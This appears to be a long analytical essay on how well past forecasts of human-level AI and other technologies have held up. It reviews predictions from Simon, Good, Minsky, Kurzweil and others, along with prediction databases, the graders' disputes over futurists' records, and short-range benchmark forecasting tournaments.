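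Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage around Simon's prediction. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some kinds of problem-solving and some services where meeting face to face matters. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything.

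Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or dig 10 metres of ditch, while a person can check 10 invoices or dig 5 metres. The machine is faster at both jobs. But in the time it takes to dig one metre, the machine could check 10 invoices, while the person could check only 2. A firm with one machine and one worker therefore gets the most done if the worker digs. This holds only while machines are scarce, because a firm that can buy another machine for less than the worker's wage doesn't need the worker.

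Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. It does show that he did not predict the end of human work. But it doesn't make the famous sentence correct, because comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon said that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, and in 1980 they couldn't do most of it at any price.

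Simon's chapter was wrong about what machines would be able to do. Its account of how people and machines would divide the work was much better, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, concludes that the chapter's predictions "hold up remarkably well". People who quote only the famous sentence about what machines could do leave out this better forecast.

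### Good, Minsky and McCarthy

I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that the brain would arrive within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he chose 1978 for a machine that would set off explosive development in science, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he expected one around 1994, plus or minus ten years.

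All those dates have passed, but Good's belief that the useful brain would probably arrive within 100 years remains open until 2059. The 1965 forecast is a probability, so one failure counts against it but doesn't refute it. If Good meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, and if he meant 90%, it is 0.81. His expected wait also grew. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in 24 years.

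Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016 without seeing it happen, but because he said "may", almost no outcome could have proved him wrong. He was more definite in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is about 25 to 30 years, so this forecast had failed by 1997 at the latest.

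John McCarthy, who had organised the field's founding conference with Minsky and others, was far more cautious by 1977. He thought progress needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". That range runs from 1982 to 2477, so the forecast is still open. It is also almost useless for our purposes, because the chance of success by 2066 is 17% if we spread the probability evenly over the years, but about 63% if we treat each doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years gets the same probability as 50 to 100.

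McCarthy may not always have been so careful. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But this is Moravec's account from 25 years later, so it does not count as a prediction by McCarthy.

### The quotation in *Life* magazine

In November 1970, *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. It quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". He reportedly added that the machine would reach genius level within months and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months later. If Minsky said this, his prediction had proved badly wrong by 1978.

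According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied making the statement as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is more credible because it came years before anyone could know that the forecast would fail. In a later interview, he said Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

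The article has other errors that readers can check. Darrach misspells the robot's name as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claims that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely move down a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. His published forecast of 1967 was optimistic. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981. Even so, a disputed quotation from such an unreliable article shouldn't count as Minsky's prediction, as it does in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions.

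### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

From the 1970s, some forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when a computer would match their estimate of the brain's. Moravec was one of the first. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes him as predicting in 1988 that computers would have "humanlike abilities by around 2010". They didn't, but given how the Archive treated Minsky, a careful scorer would check the wording in Moravec's book before recording the failure.

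Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within 30 years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. No such intelligence existed in 2023, although someone could argue that the means did, and 2030 has not yet passed.

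Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known of these forecasters, is unusual because he made enough predictions to score. Armstrong and his colleagues divided the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 judgements of them. To be generous, they counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the judgements, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were "could not classify". Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific. But in two reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of computing trends deserves more trust than his personal judgement.

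Kurzweil's most important forecasts are still open. In 2005 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that people would merge with AI in a "singularity" in 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. He also expects increasingly realistic digital copies of particular people, with their memories and personalities, towards the end of this decade. That is close to a forecast of digital persons, but it doesn't specify how realistic the copies must be. In April 2026 Kurzweil said that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest, while admitting that its definition may be vague, as 이 (2026) reports in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*.

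| Date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: a computer fools 30% of interrogators in five minutes | About 2000 | Wrong; came true by 2023–2025 |
| 1950 | Turing: people can speak of machines thinking without contradiction | 2000 | Wrong |
| 1952 | Turing: no machine has a chance in the unrestricted game | Until at least 2052 | Open |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Wrong; came true in 1997 |
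| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Wrong |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | Unclear |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: psychology's theories become programs | 1967 | Wrong |
| 1959 | Good: a useful artificial brain | 1972–1989, if by 2059 at all | Dates wrong; 2059 open |
| 1960 | Simon: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Wrong |
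| 1961 | Minsky: machines may surpass us | "Our lifetime" | Too vague to score |
| 1962 | Good: a machine sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky: AI is substantially solved | 1992–1997 | Wrong |
| 1970 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| 1970 | *Life*, attributed to Minsky: average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Excluded as unreliable |
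| 1977 | McCarthy: five to 500 years | 1982–2477 | Open |
| 1988 | Moravec: humanlike computers | About 2010 | Wrong, if the quotation is accurate |
| 1993 | Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023; 2030 at the outside | First date apparently missed; second open |
| 1999 | Kurzweil: 172 statements about 2009 | 2009, extended to 2011 | 42% of judgements favourable |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; arguable already, depending on the test |
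| 2005 | Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

The people in the table became famous partly because they said striking things, so a 1972 survey, the earliest that Muehlhauser found, is a better guide to ordinary opinion. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. The total is 101% because of rounding.

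Nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait beyond 1992. The 27% who expected a shorter wait were wrong, and so were the 32% who expected such a system by 2022, if we accept that none existed by then. The largest group, the remaining 42%, has not been proved wrong, which readers of the famous quotations might not expect. But the survey didn't measure confidence, so some of this group may have picked the last box because they had no idea.

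By 1972 the field had also had some disappointments. In 1966 an official committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation projects. Researchers might have given earlier dates if asked in 1960.

Some researchers had doubts even then. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no dates. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less reason than optimistic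 ones to write about the subject.

### Why the pioneers were optimistic

In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer conference at Dartmouth College. They thought ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and his colleagues find the proposal well thought out, though it sounds absurd now. The organisers had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models and then into working machines, and they assumed the same approach would work for intelligence.

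Early successes encouraged researchers. Computers already did calculations that only very skilled people could do, so understanding a sentence, which any child can do, looked easier, but it turned out to be harder. We find it easy to recognise a face or follow a conversation because our brains do an enormous amount of work without our noticing. Some researchers also believed that chess contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered it would be most of the way to general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

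Simon and Newell also had some evidence. One of their programs discovered proofs in logic, another group's program played fair checkers, and a third designed small electric motors. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few", but he wrongly assumed that methods that worked on small, tidy problems would keep working on large, messy ones.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

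The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this assumption in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also saw that this would happen because people use context to understand ambiguous language and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, and the programs of the time could do very little of either.

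Dreyfus went wrong when he generalised from the programs of 1965 to all computers. He suggested that the limit of what computers could do might be near, that researchers could not then work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that they would eventually need non-digital ones. Digital computers can now translate, recognise images and hold long conversations. Muehlhauser reads him more charitably, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the step-by-step symbolic methods then in use. On that reading he was largely right. Armstrong and his colleagues accept that much of his criticism was correct but judge him by what he wrote, which strongly suggests a limit on AI itself.

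In 1965 it would have been hard to know that Hubert Dreyfus was worth listening to. He had no background in AI, he contradicted its leading experts, and his tone was insulting. Muehlhauser guessed that, had he been studying the question at the time, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40. He made that guess knowing how the story turned out, so he may overestimate how well he would have judged. Dreyfus's case shows that a critic can be right about why current methods will fail but wrong about what later methods can do, and the same could be true of today's sceptics.

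### The boom in expert systems

Most of the excitement about AI in the 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. Human-level AI was not the main focus, though people often describe the decade as a second round of failed promises about it. The first commercially successful expert system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

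These systems were worth buying even without general intelligence. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Researchers also worried about the hype. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of what might follow if expectations rose too high.

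A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three relied on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed because there was some broader ambition, such as Japan's ten-year "Fifth Generation" plan for intelligent computers. But counting the whole expert-systems boom as a failed prediction of AGI would attribute to forecasters a claim that few of them made.

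### Hanson's two to four centuries

The economist Robin Hanson reached a much later date by asking researchers about past progress. In 2012 he described asking people who had worked in one area of AI for about 20 years how far their area had come towards human-level ability in that time. The typical answer was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which puts human-level AI between about 2200 and 2400.

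The method's advantage is that researchers know their own past better than the future. But Hanson asked only a few people, and there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of the distance to human ability has been covered. The calculation also assumes that progress will continue at the same speed. That assumption soon looked doubtful, because later in 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers in many other areas then switched to similar methods.

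AI Impacts later asked a far larger group a similar question, and the answers implied a wait of decades rather than centuries. Some of the difference may come from the wording or from who answered, but its size suggests that researchers saw much faster progress after 2012. Hanson's forecast is still open, since nobody can rule out a long delay over the last few abilities, but his rate of a quarter to half a percentage point a year is hard to reconcile with what AI systems have learned to do since he proposed it. Even at that rate, the end of 2326 falls a little past the middle of his range, so his estimate counts against the 2066 claim much more than against the version that allows 300 years.

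## What collections of past predictions show

Because famous predictions are a poor guide to how well people usually forecast, several researchers have assembled large collections of predictions. They search the literature, decide which passages count as predictions, put each one into a common format, and check those whose dates have passed. Their choices at each step can change the result.

A collection of past predictions can show how far in the future people tend to place an event, how much they disagree, and whether one group expects it sooner than another. Accuracy is harder to measure for an event that hasn't happened. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it has either failed or not yet come due, so we have to look at other technologies to find out how often long-range forecasts come true.

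### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection of AI forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

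Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median expert's answer in a survey. A few predictions were about AI slightly below human level or far above it, and he left their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

This made the predictions comparable but discarded a lot of information. The midpoint rule would turn John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977 into 2229, a date he never mentioned. A phrase such as "within 100 years" could mean either a range with its midpoint 50 years away or a deadline 100 years away. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to settle such cases.

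The resulting dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. A cluster 16 to 25 years ahead contained 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also plotted 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and saw much the same pattern. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions and from past failures.

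The comparison with past failures is weaker than it appears. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI within 42 years, so the failed group could include few predictions of long waits. Predictions of similar waits also need not be equally accurate. A 1960 prediction that AI would arrive in 20 years was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2012 could still come true by 2032.

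Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason to distrust experts that doesn't depend on the database. Research on expert judgement has found that it works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may get no useful feedback before retiring. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting how long known work will take and bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Many forecasts based on computing power assume that no new ideas are needed.

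### The mistake about experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column headed "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. That column marked 62 of the 95 predictions, the same number that the paper counted as "expert" predictions. Sotala suggested that the column had been misread as showing who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

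The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. A journalist who repeated a researcher's guess would therefore count as an expert, while an AI researcher who built a detailed model would count as a non-expert. The "experts" included Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and two others were in both groups.

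This study therefore doesn't support the claim that experts are no better than non-experts at predicting when AI will arrive, though the error doesn't show that experts are better. Armstrong and Sotala actually found that predictions based on "expert authority" look much like the rest. Grace doesn't find that surprising, because whether someone gives reasons on a particular occasion is probably fairly random.

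Armstrong later sorted the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who made them:

| | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, but they are very small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. The AGI researchers' optimism is better supported because it also appears in a separate analysis of the data.

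### The cleaned list

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts edited the database for its own analysis, removing survey results, duplicates, predictions that weren't about general AI, and some data that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. If someone had made several predictions within ten years, it kept only one. It also added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65.

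AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each prediction instead of one. The first was the earliest year by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the second was the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. The median was 2037 for the first year and 2033 for the second. This method has its own flaw, since it records 3000 for someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, even if they expect it much sooner.

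People who made predictions before 2000 expected AI to take about as long to arrive as people who made them after 2000. For any given number of years, the share who expected AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, a gap that could easily be chance. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other, so this is a limited test of whether opinion changed over the decades.

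All six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This optimism may come more from who chose to publish than from what the field believed, because nearly three-quarters of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected to wait more than 20 years.

Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about how to build it, but, as with the expert surveys, optimists may have been more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts thinks this selection makes AI experts in general underestimate how long AGI will take, probably by decades, and AGI researchers underestimate it even more.

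AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people to estimate how much such statements favour early dates. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements. One gave a date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the expected range.

AI Impacts describes the difference as "on the order of a decade". That is a loose summary, since the average is under six years if we count the three surveys within the range as showing no difference. But the true difference could be larger, because the database sometimes records the year a person was asked about rather than the year they expect. For example, someone who expects AI by 2030 will say yes if asked whether it will arrive by 2060, and the database records 2060.

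### Two popular claims about AI forecasts

In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. If people had spread their predictions evenly over the next 50 years, any ten-year band would have contained 20% of them, so the predictions do cluster around twenty years. But nearly two-thirds fell outside that range, so the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away is an exaggeration.

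The joke is more accurate as a claim about how the typical wait changes. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the wait would have shrunk by a year each year. In AI Impacts' cleaned list it didn't shrink, and the correlation between the date of a prediction and the wait it gave was slightly positive, at 0.13. More recently, the wait has fallen by much more than a year each year. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

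Armstrong and Sotala mention a possible motive for predicting a date about twenty years away. It is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's current career. This may motivate some forecasters, but the dates alone can't confirm it, because an honest forecaster might also think twenty years is about right.

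The other claim is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed this in 2007 as the "Maes-Garreau law", named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

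AI Impacts tested the claim differently, by comparing predictors' ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone expected to live to 80 and followed the law exactly, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits. A few people may base their predictions on the hope of living to see AI, but there is no sign that people generally do.

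### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

One of the largest studies of old technology forecasts is a 2012 report that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, wrote for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and could check 1,055 of those against later evidence.

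Of the nine characteristics the team recorded, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Six of the eight methods beat random guessing. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, which is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts.

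Experts were best at predicting which events would eventually happen, while numerical trends were better at predicting when. Simon and Newell's chess prediction, which came true 30 years late, fits this pattern. If the same is true of digital persons, expert opinion should count for more when judging the 300-year version of the claim than the version that ends in 2066.

Long-range forecasts are harder to learn from. Luke Muehlhauser searched for studies of them for Open Philanthropy. He also commissioned the team that had done one of the larger studies to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but its results were also hard to interpret. Old forecasts are often vague and seldom include the forecaster's level of confidence. There is also usually no simple method to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious.

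*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is easier to assess because it lists 100 technology predictions for that year. In 2002, Richard Albright judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser interprets the list as expressing 90–95% confidence, which would make Kahn and Wiener far too confident. At 90% confidence, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every prediction a 50% chance.

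In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky draws a more favourable conclusion from the same result. He thinks forecasters who make interesting predictions often get 40–50% of them right but are far too confident. He also cites two other studies that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, though he had read only their abstracts. It is hard to tell which rate reflects better forecasting without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

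To get a fairer sample, Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They are famous for their stories, not for being right about the future, so choosing them avoids selecting people for their past successes. Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction and left out the fiction altogether. Karnofsky's main results cover predictions at least 30 years ahead:

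| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous and near misses | Hit rate, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on phone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky rates Asimov's predictions as impressive, Clarke's as fairly solid and Heinlein's as bad, because several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as the absence of time travel.

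Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The hit rates therefore measure whether these writers foresaw a development better than they measure whether the writers knew when it would come. Among the difficult, dated predictions about technology, Asimov got five right and one wrong, Clarke got six right and five wrong, and Heinlein got his only one wrong. One more miss would lower Asimov's rate from 83% to 71%.

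Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a "prescient" prediction with no trend behind it. Clarke did better on difficult predictions (58%) than on all his predictions (47%). His boldest ideas may have been his best, or the graders may have rated some predictions as more difficult because they knew those predictions had come true.

### Why the graders disagree

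In 2022 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and reached a much harsher conclusion. He found that most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those he could score, Ray Kurzweil got 7% of his predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames the poor results on superficial knowledge, a habit of explaining everything with one big idea, and a failure to learn from past mistakes.

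Luu contrasts them with people who did better, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, whose predictions he scores at 50%. Yegge knew his field well, but he made only nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu also chose the successful forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. Another, the economist Bryan Caplan, reports winning all 23 of his bets, but he usually bets against other people's bold claims, and a forecaster can build a perfect record that way without foreseeing a major invention.

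Kurzweil's results vary enormously depending on who grades them and how:

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own review | 147 | 86% correct |
| Volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% of judgements true or weakly true |
| Volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 12% of judgements true |
| Luu, using the same volunteers' scores for 2019 | 105 | 3% of predictions true |
| Luu's own grading | 59 | 7% correct |

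The graders used different lists, and the 2019 predictions covered 20 years instead of 10, which partly explains the lower scores. But the gap between 12% and 3% comes only from how people combined the same votes. If eight volunteers judge eight predictions and each prediction gets just one vote of "true", then 12.5% of the votes are "true", although a large majority rejected every prediction. Luu therefore objects to adding up all the votes, especially since some volunteers judged many more predictions than others.

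He instead averages the votes on each prediction, where 1 means true and 5 means false, and rounds to the nearest score. This can be too harsh. If seven volunteers vote "true" and one votes "false", the average of 1.5 rounds to 2, so a single dissenter stops the prediction from counting as true. Luu accepts that other methods are reasonable. Taking the median vote on each prediction would avoid both problems.

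Luu and Karnofsky disagree about the science-fiction writers mostly because they differ on what counts as correct. Karnofsky's percentages leave out both ambiguous cases and near misses, while Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases and count near misses as wrong. Arb put ambiguous cases and near misses in one category, so under Luu's rule Asimov's score would fall between 35% and 44%. Luu would also refuse to score some of the predictions that Arb called unambiguously right. One of these, that people "may well" use computers to their fullest to foster creativity, could hardly turn out false.

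Karnofsky's purpose also differs from Luu's. He wants to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, so he gives credit for good ideas that came true only roughly. He had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and Luu accuses him of rounding the results up to suit that view. But Karnofsky published the full data, and Arb offered critics $5 for each entry they persuaded it to correct.

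Graders don't always agree, even when they use the same rules. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to extract predictions from an article by Asimov and score them with Arb's system. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had extracted, and its scores were generally harsher. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model closer to Arb, so two independent graders might agree less often. The number of predictions the model extracted also varied from 12 to 17 across repeated runs on the same article.

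A near miss should count as false for the 2066 claim, because the claim has written conditions and a system must meet all of them. This doesn't justify giving the claim Kurzweil's 7%, which comes from a list with many short deadlines, including a voice-activated typewriter by 1985. A prediction that failed by its deadline might still have come true within 40 years.

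## How recent short-range AI forecasts have scored

Short-range forecasts of AI progress are much easier to grade than Kurzweil's or Asimov's predictions because most name a number and a date, such as the best score on a test by the end of the year. Many have now come due, and grading them can show whether today's forecasters tend to expect too little progress or too much. A consistent error in either direction would be a reason to adjust the same groups' long-range dates.

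### Early forecasts of test scores

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The forecasts covered periods ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares those answers with the site's combined forecast when each question closed.

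Each forecast was a curve that gave a probability to every possible value. To look for bias, Prieto checked where on the curve the true value fell. Suppose forecasters give a 90% chance that the best score on some test will be below 70%, and the best score turns out to be 70%. That result falls at the 90th percentile of their forecast, so progress was faster than they expected. One such result means little, but over many questions an unbiased forecaster's results should spread evenly across the percentiles. A cluster near the top would mean that the forecasters had underestimated progress.

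Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new machine-learning papers. They also tended to overestimate growth in economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but not by a statistically significant amount.

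Prieto doubted that all the questions were good enough to show that AI improves faster on tests than in the world. One measure of computing power was the total capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research.

The tournament's forecasts weren't especially good either. About 70% beat a flat curve, which treats all allowed values as equally likely. Their average log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this kind on Metaculus. Most also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the tournament is now mainly of historical interest.

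Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a narrower set of forecasts in 2021. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a collection of contest mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters predicted that the best AI would score 12.7% on MATH by the end of June 2022, but it scored 50.3%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, presents this as part of a pattern in which forecasters keep underestimating progress and experts underestimate it even more. The second year's results were less one-sided. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts by then, and he reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result was slightly below his median and the MMLU result slightly above. Metaculus did about as well as he did, while forecasters on another site, Hypermind,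 were far too low on MMLU. He judged that AI experts had done better than superforecasters in a separate tournament, which reversed the impression he had formed from hallway conversations. He suspects that experts take more care when they are asked for numbers and paid for accuracy.

The MATH result also depended on the question's rule against calculators, which excluded models that ran code. The best score that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%.

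### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, scored the first 38 of its 172 questions in 2025. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions:

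| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad, the experts' Brier penalty is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955. These penalties are close, although the experts gave the event almost four times as much probability. A logarithmic penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, separates the groups more clearly. It is 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

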